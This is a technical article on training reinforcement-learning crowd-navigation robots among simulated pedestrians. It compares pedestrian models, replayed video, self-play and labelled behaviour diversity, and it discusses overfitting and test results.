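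In the same study, the straight-and-stop robot also did about as well as the best of four learned planners. Van Der Meer and colleagues repeated the test four years later and got a different result. SARL reached its goal in nearly every episode, whichever model moved the pedestrians, while the success rates of the two crude robots and the ORCA robot fell markedly as the crowd grew. The later results show that learned planners can do better than driving straight. Both studies indicate that tests among ORCA pedestrians alone may not be fully informative.

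### Training on one model and testing on another

Van Der Meer and colleagues designed their study, whose journal version appeared in January 2026, mainly to compare pedestrian models. They trained three kinds of network (CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL) against three kinds of pedestrian (ORCA, social force and headed social force) in three layouts: people crossing a circle, people streaming towards the robot in a space three metres wide, and a random mixture of the two. This made 27 planners, each trained for 10,000 episodes. They then tested each planner for 3,000 episodes against all three pedestrian models, in both the circle and the stream, with 5 to 25 people.

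The researchers looked most closely at SARL trained on the mixture of layouts. Its performance depended more on the pedestrians it trained among than on those it met in the test. The table compares the three versions' average results across all three test crowds.

| Trained among | Efficiency | Behaviour near people |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | Slower than with headed social force | Least time spent more than 0.5 m from everyone; harshest acceleration, especially in dense crowds |
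| Social force | Slower than with headed social force | Most time spent more than 0.5 m from everyone; gentlest acceleration; least affected by crowd size |
| Headed social force | Shortest paths and times | Between the other two |

The differences in efficiency were modest. Average times to the goal were all between roughly 17 and 19 seconds, and average accelerations were between about 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second squared.

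Changes from one crowd to another were larger. Van Der Meer and colleagues compared each planner's results among unfamiliar pedestrians with its results among the kind it had trained with. The two planners trained on force-based models spent more time at a comfortable distance in ORCA crowds, up to about 1.8 times as much when the crowds were dense. The planner trained on ORCA accelerated harder in force-based crowds. Acceleration mostly changed by no more than about a fifth in either direction.

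Van Der Meer and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation from force-based training. But part of the effect must come from differences in how hard the crowds are, because their crude robots, which had no training, also did best among ORCA pedestrians and worst among social force ones. Any planner should improve when it moves from a hard crowd to an easy one and get worse when it moves the other way. The averages over all three test crowds avoid this problem and also rank ORCA training last for behaviour near people, so they are stronger evidence for preferring a force-based model.

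The study provides less evidence about collisions. The learned planners failed only by timing out, so the choice of training model made no measurable difference to how often they hit someone. This may be because the pedestrians in the tests could see the robot and step aside.

The two studies contradict each other on which model produces the more cautious robot. Mavrogiannis and colleagues found that ORCA training made planners more conservative, while social force training made them faster but more prone to collisions. Van Der Meer and colleagues found social force training to be the more cautious option. Their version of the model adds a sideways push that helps people step around each other, and their layouts also differed, but neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement. Knowing which pedestrian model was used is evidently not enough to predict what a robot will learn from it,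 because the settings matter too.

### Hiding the robot from the pedestrians

The researchers made the robot invisible to the simulated people until the tests began, so the 27 planners could not learn to rely on people making way for it. Two planners from 2026 were also trained with an invisible robot. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) present one of them, JESSI, which steers from laser scans, in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*. They hid the robot so that its policy would take full responsibility for avoiding people. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* calls the same practice "ghost mode". The two research teams overlap, so their papers are not independent endorsements of the method.

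The benefit follows from the ORCA calculation, because the robot must supply all of the change $u$ to avoid a collision if a pedestrian supplies none. In tests with up to ten people and five obstacles, the three versions of JESSI hit a person in at most 0.3 per cent of episodes. The leg-sensing planner, tested in six unfamiliar layouts, drove into a person or an obstacle in 3.3 per cent of episodes. In another 0.9 per cent, it touched a person when it was nearly stationary or when the person was outside the zone in front of it.

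These rates come from tests in which the pedestrians could see the robot and react to it. Neither study gives a collision rate for people absorbed in their phones, who behave more like the pedestrians in training. The two studies also did not train a matching planner with the robot visible to pedestrians, so it is unknown how much of the low collision rate is due to hiding the robot during training.

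The drawback is that the robot never learns to cooperate. If it was invisible to pedestrians throughout training, nobody ever made room when it tried to edge into a dense crowd. It therefore learns to expect that an approaching person will not move over, and its value function rates waiting or taking a detour too highly.

Some results fit this account. In the 2025 comparison, planners trained only against the oncoming stream kept farther from people than those trained in the circle, and sometimes ran out of time as a result. JESSI timed out in 2.6 to 4.0 per cent of episodes, far more often than it hit anyone. But the leg-sensing planner timed out in only 0.7 per cent, so hiding the robot from pedestrians does not always make it hesitant. A few timeouts are acceptable for a delivery robot that has time to wait, if it no longer depends on pedestrians to move out of its way.

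### Self-play

By contrast, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning World Transition Model for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, considered it unreasonable for simulated pedestrians to ignore the robot or follow preset rules, because real people and robots influence each other. In their simulator, all agents ran the same policy and could not communicate, but they differed in size, shape, starting position and goal. As the policy improved, the robot therefore met more capable pedestrians, and the agents had to learn for themselves how to share space.

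Self-play needs no model of how people walk. It also exactly reproduces the conditions of deployment when the other agents are robots running the same software, as in a warehouse fleet. Its weakness among people is that copies of one policy share the same habits, including arbitrary ones.

A head-on meeting shows why. Let each agent step to its own right with probability $p$ and to its own left otherwise. Two agents that both step right get past each other, as do two that both step left. If one steps right and the other left, they are still in each other's way. Between two copies of the same policy, this happens with probability

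$$2p(1-p).$$

The conflict disappears at $p=1$, where everyone keeps right, and at $p=0$, where everyone keeps left. Training pushes the policy towards one of these two conventions, and chance can decide which. Both score perfectly in self-play, so the training score doesn't distinguish them. But if the robot is then used among people of whom 70 per cent step right, it is blocked at 30 per cent of meetings if it learned to keep right and at 70 per cent if it learned to keep left.

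A robot and a pedestrian who block each other's way may not collide, since either can still stop. But a network trained only with copies of itself gets little practice recovering from mismatches that those copies have learned to avoid. Cui and colleagues argue for self-play on the grounds that it is realistic, but do not compare it with training that uses hidden robots or rule-based crowds.

### Replaying recorded people

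A simulator can replay recordings, moving each pedestrian along a path that a real person took, with the original speed, pauses and turns. This avoids having to choose a rule for how people move. However, the recorded pedestrians cannot react to the robot, so it is in effect invisible to them again. They may also swerve around somebody who is missing from the simulation, such as the person who carried the camera through the crowd.

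Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, tested whether these drawbacks matter. They took 44 walking-tour videos from 29 cities and used software to estimate where the ground was passable and where each pedestrian walked. Twenty-five videos supplied 33.8 hours of training material, cut into 6,075 clips of 20 seconds. The robot was free to leave the camera's route, while the pedestrians followed their recorded paths.

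The reconstruction is imperfect. When the simulated robot followed the route taken by the person with the camera, the simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21 per cent of clips. Few of these can have been real collisions, so many close passes must be counted as collisions because of errors in the estimated positions or a collision test that is too strict.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same network in the same scenes with two kinds of reactive pedestrian. Social force pedestrians tried to follow their recorded paths but gave way to the robot and to one another. The others moved according to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts people's movements. The researchers trained it on the same videos, and it also took the robot's movements into account. The table gives success rates on 2,155 clips from cities not used in training.

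| Trained among | Tested among replayed people | Tested among social force people | Tested among Trajectron++ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed people | 91.4% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Social force people | 75.6% | 88.7% | 75.5% |
| Trajectron++ people | 90.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% |

The planner trained on recordings outperformed the one trained among social force pedestrians, even in social force crowds. The planner trained among social force pedestrians hit someone in 7.6 per cent of episodes when people gave way as they had in training and in 21.1 per cent when they did not, as one would expect if it had learned to count on others to move. Training among reactive pedestrians does not always have this effect. The planner trained with Trajectron++ collided with replayed people in only 5.7 per cent of episodes.

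The gap between replay and Trajectron++ was wider in Arena, a separate simulator with realistic streets and reactive social force pedestrians. The planner trained on replay succeeded in 81.2 per cent of 160 scenarios, compared with 70.0 per cent for the one trained with Trajectron++ and 58.1 per cent for the one trained with social force. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned model of pedestrians may smooth away rare behaviour and accumulate errors as it runs, whereas a recording preserves the original movements.

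They then put two of the planners on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training. In each trial, the robot had to reach a goal 8 to 10 metres away during one of five scripted encounters with people. Each planner went through every encounter twice in an indoor scene and twice in an outdoor one, for a total of 20 trials. A trial failed if the robot hit a fixed obstacle, came within 0.3 metres of a person or did not reach the goal.

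| Controller | Indoors | Outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replayed people | 9/10 | 10/10 | 19/20 |
| Trained with Trajectron++ | 7/10 | 8/10 | 15/20 |
| MPPI, a standard controller that compares many sampled paths | 5/10 | 3/10 | 8/20 |

The result favours the simpler form of training, but the lead over Trajectron++ is only four trials. By Fisher's exact test, two equally reliable planners would show a gap at least that large in nearly one comparison in five. The people also followed a script, and all three controllers had the same collision monitor as a backup. Nineteen successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from 1 to 24 per cent. The trials do show that a planner can cope with real people who react to it, even if the simulated people in its training never did. Their agreement with the much larger simulator tests makes a real advantage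 likely.

### Signs of overfitting

A drop in success among new pedestrians is the most direct sign that a planner has overfitted to its training crowd, provided that the developer allows for how hard the new crowd is. A second planner's results can help estimate that difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' results, the planner trained among social force pedestrians scored 13 points lower in replayed crowds than in social force crowds. The replay-trained planner's success differed by only 2 points between the same two crowds. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 11, a fair estimate of how much the first planner depended on the kind of pedestrian it trained with.

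Sigal and colleagues tested planners trained among five ORCA pedestrians in crowds that mixed ORCA and social force pedestrians. SARL succeeded in 83 per cent of episodes, CADRL in 73 and LSTM-RL in 56, all well below their scores in the original test. The success rate of a robot steered by ORCA, which requires no training, fell from nearly 100 per cent to 36. But the new crowds were also larger or denser, so the drops cannot be attributed to the pedestrian model alone.

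A developer can easily test whether a planner relies on pedestrians to avoid the robot by running the same episodes twice, once with the robot visible to pedestrians and once with it hidden. A planner that avoids pedestrians itself should perform almost as well when the robot is hidden. If collisions rise sharply, the planner was relying on pedestrians to move out of the way. If the straight-and-stop robot performs as well as the trained planner, the test is too easy to reveal overfitting.

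Errors in the value function can warn developers before any collision. In one scene described by Sigal and colleagues, the ORCA-trained SARL planner assigned high values to continuing at full speed through a dense part of a mixed crowd, and the robot hit a pedestrian three seconds later. Developers can record the return the network predicts at each step and compare it with the return that follows. If the two agree in the training crowd but the predictions are consistently too high in another, the network's learned values do not carry over to the new pedestrians.

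A planner can also overfit to the way pedestrians appear to its sensors. A laser scanner near the floor detects two moving legs, while most simulators draw a person as a single disc. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* describes a planner that was trained on discs and then tested on simulated legs. It succeeded in 73.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 95.1 per cent for a version trained on legs. The disc-trained version also reached its goal faster than any other planner in the test, and it stopped for people in front of it only 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the leg-trained version. Fast travel with so few stops is a warning sign, even if a developer has not yet seen a collision.

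Finally, a developer can add more varied training data and see whether results on unseen scenes improve. Wang and colleagues got 81.8 per cent success and a pedestrian collision rate of 13.5 per cent with a quarter of their videos, 88.2 and 5.0 per cent with half, and 91.4 and 4.4 per cent with all of them. Most of the reduction in collisions came from the first doubling, but the second still raised success by 3.2 percentage points.

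## Training against many pedestrian policies

A developer who fears that a planner will overfit to one kind of simulated pedestrian can train it among several kinds. If policy $k$ moves the pedestrians in a share $w_k$ of the training episodes, training maximises the weighted average

$$\bar J(\pi_\theta)=\sum_k w_k\,J(\pi_\theta\mid k),$$

where $J(\pi_\theta\mid k)$ is the robot's expected return among pedestrians of kind $k$. Even a small share can change what the robot learns. Since SARL's reward accepts up to an 8 per cent risk of collision to save a second, always waiting becomes a better habit than always going first once more than 8 per cent of people refuse to make room. A network that can tell the two kinds of people apart in time does better still, because it can go first with one and wait for the other. Variety can therefore make a robot more cautious or more adaptable, depending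 partly on what it can observe.

### Mixing the two standard models

The easiest way to vary a crowd is to use both ORCA and the social force model. In *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a planner simultaneously in four environments, pairing each of two layouts with an ORCA crowd and a social force crowd. They kept the two crowds separate because ORCA assumes that everyone cooperates, so pedestrians in a mixed crowd bump into each other. For comparison, they trained the same network in the same layouts with only ORCA pedestrians, and again with only social force pedestrians. They tested each planner in 500 environments for each of five test settings.

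The ORCA-trained planner beat the social force one in ORCA crowds and lost to it in social force crowds. The planner trained on both pedestrian models beat the two single-model planners in every setting, even in the crowds they had trained in. It succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of episodes in a random layout with obstacles and in more than 99 per cent of circle crossings. In the fifth setting, a circle of five robots steered by learned policies, both single-model planners did poorly. The planner trained on both models had some experience with such robots, because every training environment included a second robot running the same network.

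The simulated people moved at most 0.5 metres per second, slower than the robot and well under half of normal walking speed. Yao and colleagues also ran the planner on a small robot in halls and a narrow corridor. They report that the robot completed most runs safely but failed in a few cases to avoid a person in front of it, and they give no counts.

Two years later, Sigal and colleagues put both kinds of pedestrian into the same crowd, with random body sizes and with preferred speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. They also tried a curriculum, a training sequence that gets harder. For the first 5,000 episodes, the robot met five people crossing a circle. For the next 5,000, it met ten people, some standing still and the rest crossing a square. The tests used mixed crowds about twice as large or twice as dense as those in training. The table gives SARL's results over 200 test episodes.

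| SARL's training | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA people, circle only | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Mixed people, circle only | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| ORCA people, circle then square | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| ORCA people in the circle, then mixed people in the square | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Mixing pedestrian policies alone made almost no difference. The curriculum alone more than halved collisions but made the robot time out. Using both raised success by 12 points, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance in the test episodes, though the paper reports no repeated training runs. The order of training also seems to matter, because planners generally did worse when the layout changed at random between episodes.

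The other two networks gained little. With both changes, CADRL's success rate rose from 73 to 74 per cent, but its collision rate also rose, from 16 to 24 per cent. LSTM-RL's success rate fell from 56 to 49 per cent. Sigal and colleagues conclude that these networks lack the capacity to use the extra variety. CADRL, for instance, assesses one pedestrian at a time.

The difference in test crowds may explain why mixing alone helped in 2021 but not in 2023. Yao's team tested each single-model planner among people who all followed the other model, which readily exposes overfitting. In the 2023 tests, some of the people still followed ORCA, as they had in the basic training. Those tests also used the same two models as the mixed training, so they tested planners on larger crowds more than on unfamiliar people.

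### Varying how people respond to the robot

A crowd can also vary in how readily people react to the robot. *Training* with a hidden robot, as JESSI's developers did, sets that reaction to zero for everybody. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, let it differ from person to person. At the start of an episode, each simulated pedestrian $i$ draws a probability of responding, $\rho_i$, from a range around the crowd's average $\bar\rho$. While the robot is in view, a random draw at each step decides whether the person takes it into account:

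$$\rho_i\sim\mathcal U(\bar\rho-\delta,\ \bar\rho+\delta),\qquad \xi_{i,t}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(\rho_i).$$

If $\xi_{i,t}=1$, the person's ORCA calculation includes the robot. If it is 0, the person avoids everybody except the robot. A filter requires several identical draws in a row before the behaviour changes, so people do not switch rapidly between noticing and ignoring the robot.

The robot never receives these values. Its network, a transformer with a memory, receives only people's positions relative to the robot and has to infer from their movements who is giving way. Training starts with $\bar\rho$ at 0.8 and lowers it in steps to zero as the robot succeeds more often. In experiments, this schedule gave faster and steadier learning than a fixed difficulty. The table shows success rates over 500 episodes per setting.

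| Test crowd | H2INT | SARL | Robot steered by ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, average response 0.7 | 99% | 88% | 97% |
| 20 people, average response 0.3 | 94% | 73% | 78% |
| 20 people, no response | 95% | 53% | 69% |
| 30 people, no response | 88% | 45% | 43% |

H2INT performs almost as well when people stop cooperating. All its failures in these tests were collisions rather than timeouts, and it collided in 12 per cent of episodes in the hardest crowd. It also succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of episodes in three layouts it had not trained in, with 30 people who responded to varying degrees.

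The paper does not isolate the effect of the varied crowd. Its ablations, which remove one component at a time, change only the network, and the comparison includes no version trained with a constant response rate. The reward may also matter, since H2INT's collision penalty is twice its goal reward, whereas SARL's original penalty is a quarter of its goal reward. The real-world evidence is one illustrated run through an exhibition venue, which the robot completed without a collision.

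*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea, with one group of pedestrians who adapt to the robot and another who do not.

*Willingness* to help others can vary on a continuous scale too. Chung, Oh and colleagues, in *MAC-ID*, train one policy for all pedestrians and give each of them a number $\phi$, the local coordination factor. A pedestrian's reward is

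$$r_i=r_i^{\text{own}}+\phi_i\,\bar r_i^{\text{neighbours}},$$

where the second term averages the rewards of everyone within five metres. Suppose stepping aside costs a person 0.1 and gains the only neighbour 0.3. With $\phi=1$ the step is worth 0.2 and the person takes it. With $\phi=0$ it is worth −0.1, and a selfish person walks on. With $\phi=-1$ it is worth −0.4, because this person gains from obstructing others. The break-even value is one third.

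Changing $\phi$ alters the pedestrians' behaviour as intended. With 50 pedestrians in a 50-metre square, moving $\phi$ from the most hostile sixth of its range to the most helpful sixth cut the average time a pedestrian spent in collision from 58 time steps per episode to 9. The share who reached their goals with fewer than ten collisions rose from 41 to 64 per cent. Even the helpful pedestrians were therefore clumsy by human standards, and Chung and colleagues say that unnatural jittering remains a fault. They also trained robots among pedestrians with the full range of $\phi$, but did not compare them with robots trained at a single value. *MAC-ID* can therefore produce varied crowds, but there is no evidence yet that training in them makes a robot safer.

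### Training each pedestrian policy separately

Another option is to train several pedestrian networks independently, each from its own random starting weights, and put them all in the simulator. This takes a lot of compute, because five networks need five training runs and an agent's experience improves only its own network. The resulting policies may also be nearly the same.

The left-or-right convention in self-play illustrates the problem. If each training run is equally likely to settle on keeping left or keeping right, five runs will all produce networks that keep to the same side only one time in sixteen. But if a slight asymmetry in the simulator makes nine runs in ten settle on the right, all five networks will keep to the same side 59 per cent of the time.

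In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) wanted a simulated robot to set a table, tidy a house or unpack groceries with partners that were not part of its training. When they trained a population of partners from different random initial weights, most behaved alike, for instance by always reaching for the bowl first. A robot trained with this population did not adapt to a partner that preferred to fetch the fruit.

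They replaced the population with a single network that receives a behaviour label as an extra input, and rewarded it when a second network could predict the label from the partner's recent actions. A robot trained with these partners had 35 per cent higher success with unfamiliar partners, averaged over the three tasks, than a robot trained by an earlier population method, and was 32 per cent more efficient. This is the closest available comparison between separately trained partners and a labelled policy, but it introduces the shared network and the reward for variety together, so their effects can't be separated. Choosing between a bowl and a piece of fruit is also very different from avoiding people in a corridor.

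### One policy with several behaviours

Ng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Generalization of Unseen Crowd Behaviors*, applied labels to crowd navigation. They use self-play in which each agent draws one of $M$ labels at random at the start of each episode. The network converts the label into a list of 32 numbers and uses it together with the laser readings, so the same readings can lead to different commands under different labels.

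Nothing in the ordinary reward makes the network use the label, and ignoring it is the easiest solution. The researchers therefore add a bonus. Two small networks, called discriminators, try to guess an agent's label $z$. One sees the state $s$ and the action $a$, while the other sees only the state. At each step the agent receives

$$r^{\text{int}}=\log q_\psi(z\mid s,a)-\log q_\phi(z\mid s),$$

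where $q_\psi$ and $q_\phi$ are the probabilities that the two discriminators give to the true label. The bonus is large when the action gives away a label that the state alone does not.

Suppose there are five labels and a robot is heading straight for an obstacle. From the state alone, each label has a probability of 0.2. If agents with labels 2 and 4 steer left and the rest steer right, a left turn narrows the label to two candidates, so the bonus is $\ln(0.5/0.2)=0.92$. A right turn narrows it to three, so the bonus is $\ln(0.33/0.2)=0.51$. If every agent steered right, the action would give no information about the label and the bonus would be zero.

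The subtraction matters when labels lead agents to different places. If agents with label 2 always walk along the left wall, the state-only discriminator can identify them from their position, and subtracting its score removes the bonus. To earn the bonus, agents must act differently from agents with other labels in the same situation. The robot needs to encounter these differences in training to learn that two people in the same spot may do different things.

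### Deriving the bonus

The quantity behind the bonus is the mutual information between action and label given the state. It measures how much an observer who already knows the state learns about the label by seeing the action. Ng and colleagues write their objective as the information that state and action together carry about the label, minus the information in the state alone. By the chain rule for mutual information,

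$$I(S,A;Z)-I(S;Z)=I(A;Z\mid S)=H(Z\mid S)-H(Z\mid S,A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the label. Entropy is the expected value of minus the log probability, so

$$I(A;Z\mid S)=\mathbb E\big[\log p(z\mid s,a)-\log p(z\mid s)\big].$$

Computing the true probabilities $p$ is impossible in a simulator with continuous positions and velocities, so the bonus uses the learned $q_\psi$ and $q_\phi$ instead.

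The paper's intermediate lines have both signs reversed. Taken literally, they would reward agents for being indistinguishable. The reward formula and the training algorithm have the correct signs, so the error does not affect the method.

A second problem concerns the paper's description of the result as a lower bound on the information. Writing KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative, the average bonus is

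$$\mathbb E[r^{\text{int}}]=I(A;Z\mid S)-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,q_\psi)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q_\phi)\big].$$

Errors by the state-and-action discriminator make the bonus too small, while errors by the state-only discriminator make it too large. The bonus can therefore be above or below the true value, and it is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the state-only discriminator is exact. In practice, when the state-only discriminator lags behind, the bonus rewards agents for going to different places until the discriminator catches up. The method can still work well if both discriminators stay reasonably accurate, but the bonus can rise without the agents' behavior becoming more varied.

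During training, PPO maximises the ordinary reward plus 0.1 times the bonus. With five equally likely labels, the information cannot exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, so with accurate discriminators the bonus adds at most about 0.16 per step on average. The researchers add random noise to the discriminators' inputs to prevent overfitting, which presumably also makes it harder for agents to earn the bonus through tiny movements that reveal their labels.

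### Results in six unseen crowds

Ng and colleagues trained five agents at a time in a 20-metre-square room, with goals at least 10 metres away. Each agent was a simulated robot half a metre wide, with a laser scanner that had a range of 10 metres in every direction. In the tests, one robot kept label 0 throughout and four other agents acted as pedestrians. The robot faced six kinds of crowd that it had not trained with. Each result covers 1,000 episodes.

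The table compares three planners. One was trained with ordinary self-play, which is equivalent to training with a single behaviour. Another has an additional safety-zone reward that encourages it to keep away from others. The last was trained with five behaviours.

| Unseen crowd | One behaviour | Safety zone | Five behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained policies | 63% | 86% | 87% |
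| The same, with the robot hidden from them | 55% | 77% | 85% |
| Robot hidden, walking speeds scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 | 59% | 81% | 86% |
| Policies trained for half the usual time | 52% | 67% | 72% |
| Velocity-obstacle rule of the ORCA type | 59% | 69% | 78% |
| Social force model | 43% | 61% | 77% |
| Average | 55% | 74% | 81% |

The first row shows a risk of self-play. The ordinary planner failed in more than a third of episodes, even though the pedestrians had learned in the same way and differed from it mainly in their random seed. The paper doesn't report how the planner did among exact copies of itself, so the size of the drop in performance is unknown.

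The five-behaviour planner did better in every crowd, most clearly among social force pedestrians. Pedestrians in the second and third rows cannot sense the robot, according to the crowd definitions. The paper's lists of non-reactive crowds are inconsistent with each other, so its general statements about reactive and non-reactive people are hard to use.

The safety-zone planner, which changed only the reward, raised average success by 18 points, compared with 26 for the five behaviours, but the change also made it slower. The planners' average delay and detour, relative to a direct run to the goal, were as follows:

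| Planner | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 3.1 s | 4.7 m |
| Safety zone | 5.1 s | 11.2 m |
| Five behaviours | 2.5 s | 3.4 m |

The safety-zone planner keeps clear of all pedestrians without distinguishing between them. The five-behaviour planner collided less often without taking such long detours, which suggests that it better predicts where pedestrians might go. A developer can combine the two methods by adding a safety-zone reward to training with labelled agents, but Ng and colleagues did not try this.

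They then moved the best planner to a model of a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, in the more realistic Gazebo simulator. The robot met three to eight social force pedestrians in an open area about 10 metres square. In 100 episodes per map, the best planner succeeded 81 per cent of the time in a warehouse and 69 per cent in a hospital, compared with 40 and 37 per cent for the planner with one behaviour. The improvement is about as large as in the original simulator, so it does not depend on that simulator's details.

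An average success rate of 81 per cent means the planner fails in nearly one episode in five, even with only four pedestrians in a large room. Collisions caused most of the failures, though the paper gives no separate collision rate. The training simulator recorded a collision whenever a laser reading fell below half a metre. If the tests used the same rule and the scanner sat in the middle of the robot, some of the recorded collisions were passes with 15 to 25 centimetres to spare. The planner would then be less dangerous than the success rate suggests, but still far from fit for a hospital.

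All the pedestrians were simulated, and in four of the six crowds they were learned robot policies. Separately trained policies were used only as test pedestrians, so the experiment does not show whether training among them would have worked as well as training with labels.

### Which part of the method helps

Ng and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the bonus removed. They also measured how much behavior differs between labels, using the average KL divergence between the action distributions of each pair of labels over 1,000 recorded steps.

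| Bonus | Average success | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 81% | 1.10 |
| State-and-action term only | 78% | 0.48 |
| State-only term, rewarding different places | 70% | 0.17 |
| None | 55% | 0 |

Greater differences in action go with higher success, but most of the benefit comes from the first increases in difference. The crudest bonus brings 15 of the 26 points, while raising the difference from 0.48 to 1.10 brings only three more. Chance differences between training runs could explain those three points, but much less easily the full 26. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with dense crowds, success varied by 6.7 points from run to run without their extra signal, and Ng's paper reports no spread between runs.

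The ranking conflicts with the advice of Szot and colleagues, who argue against measuring variety by actions because different actions can lead to the same result. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict. A robot arm can reach a bowl through many combinations of joint movements that make no difference to its partner, whereas changing a moving robot's velocity almost always changes where it goes, so different actions lead to different encounters.

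The tested robot shares its network with the agents around it, so the bonus changes the robot's own exploration as well as the crowd's behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the robot trying more varied manoeuvres during training. To separate the two effects, a developer could freeze the labelled agents after training and train a new robot among them without any bonus. Szot's team used a similar two-stage procedure.

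### Choosing the kinds of behaviour

Labels learned through a bonus produce behaviours that differ in whatever way is easiest for the network to learn. In one of Ng's illustrations, five labelled agents pass a fixed obstacle, some on the left and some on the right, at slightly different speeds. Nothing guarantees that any label will correspond to a person who stops to read a message. A developer who knows what kinds of people the robot will meet should therefore program at least some behaviours by hand.

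*Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how groups of pedestrians differ, using videos of six places, including a university campus, a primary school and a shopping area.

| Group | Average speed while moving | Median length of a stop | Median distance to nearest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 1.09 m/s | 3.5 s | 1.12 m |
| Children | 0.90 m/s | 5.5 s | 0.59 m |
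| Adults with a child | 0.87 m/s | 5.0 s | 0.67 m |
| Phone users | 1.05 m/s | 7.6 s | 1.70 m |
| People on personal vehicles | 2.85 m/s | 4.0 s | 1.99 m |

Phone users walk almost as fast as other adults but stop for twice as long, and a quarter of their stops last more than 25 seconds. Randomising walking speed would not reproduce these stops. Malmir and colleagues simulate crowds with stops of one to three seconds, which are shorter than the median stop of any group in the table. Children stay close to others, so a robot should not plan to pass through a half-metre gap between an adult and a child.

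Lee and colleagues built a crowd generator from these data and trained four planners with it. They trained the same four with CrowdES, a 2025 generator that does not learn how such attributes affect behaviour, and tested all of them in crowds from both generators. Planners trained with the new generator had lower collision rates than those trained with CrowdES in all eight comparisons. For RGL, a graph-based planner, the rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent among CrowdES pedestrians and from 12.7 to 7.4 per cent among the new ones. The improvement among CrowdES pedestrians is more persuasive, because the comparison planner had trained with those pedestrians.

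CrowdNav++, the weakest of the four, collided less but also reached its goal less often, with success falling from 61 to 55 per cent in CrowdES crowds. The new generator also makes people's movement more realistic in general, so the attributes may not explain all of the improvement. But it understates the differences it was built to capture. With stops included, real adults in the videos averaged 0.30 metres per second faster than children, while the gap between generated adults and children was only 0.15.

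Randomising the settings of an existing pedestrian model takes less work. The survey by Shen and colleagues describes a 2025 method that varies ORCA's body radius, speed and planning horizon, so that simulated pedestrians differ in how much space they want and how early they react, though they all still follow ORCA's rule of shared avoidance. Adding random noise to ORCA pedestrians is even simpler, but *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) points out that real people do not deviate randomly.

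A developer can see which pedestrian behaviours matter, whatever method produced them, by training a small planner on each one and testing it on the others. Behaviour B is worth adding to training if a planner trained only on behaviour A does noticeably worse among B pedestrians than one trained on B. ORCA and social force meet this criterion in Yao's results. The developer should keep at least one kind of pedestrian out of training so that the final test can use an unfamiliar crowd.

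### Choosing the number

More behaviours require more training because each label gets only a share of the experience. Ng and colleagues varied the number of labels and the number of network updates.

| Behaviours | Updates | Updates per behaviour | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 55% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 81% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 76% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 250 | 58% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 82% |
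| 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 82% |

With the same total training, twenty behaviours were hardly better than one. With 1,000 updates per behaviour, the results for ten and twenty recovered, but they were only a point better than five and took two and four times as many updates. Five is a sensible starting number for this room and this robot. The table has no result for one behaviour trained for 20,000 updates, so part of the recovery may come from longer training.

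Crowd size also affects the training budget. When the researchers trained and tested with ten agents, the labels raised average success from under 40 per cent to 72 per cent. With twenty agents, average success with the labels reached only about 50 per cent. Collisions end episodes sooner in more crowded rooms, which slows learning. The paper does not report whether more updates would have helped with twenty agents.

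With accurate discriminators, $e$ raised to the average bonus gives a rough count of the distinct behaviours. For example, if seeing an action narrows twenty equally likely labels to four, the labels form five distinguishable groups and the bonus averages $\ln(20/4)=1.6$. If the average bonus is 1.1 instead, the twenty labels produce only about three distinct behaviours.

### How useless variety shows

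Pedestrians who walk badly can produce a high diversity score. In the comparison of crowd simulators in *CrowdVLA* (2026), the method with the most diverse movements owed its score largely to unstable agents, some of which never reached their goals or wandered off without limit. Developers should therefore check that pedestrians under each label still reach their goals. *MAC-ID*'s most hostile setting fails this check in a very dense crowd of 200, where under 5 per cent of pedestrians reached their goals with fewer than ten collisions. A robot trained there would mostly practise avoiding pedestrians who keep colliding. The survey by Shen and colleagues describes another crowd model from 2025 that rewards pedestrians for taking recognisably different paths, but also constrains them to head for their goals and avoid collisions.

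Behaviours can also differ in ways that don't matter to the robot. If one label makes people sway slightly as they walk, a discriminator may recognise it easily, but the robot's best response stays the same. The bonus will then be high even though the planners in the cross-test perform equally well whichever label the pedestrians have.

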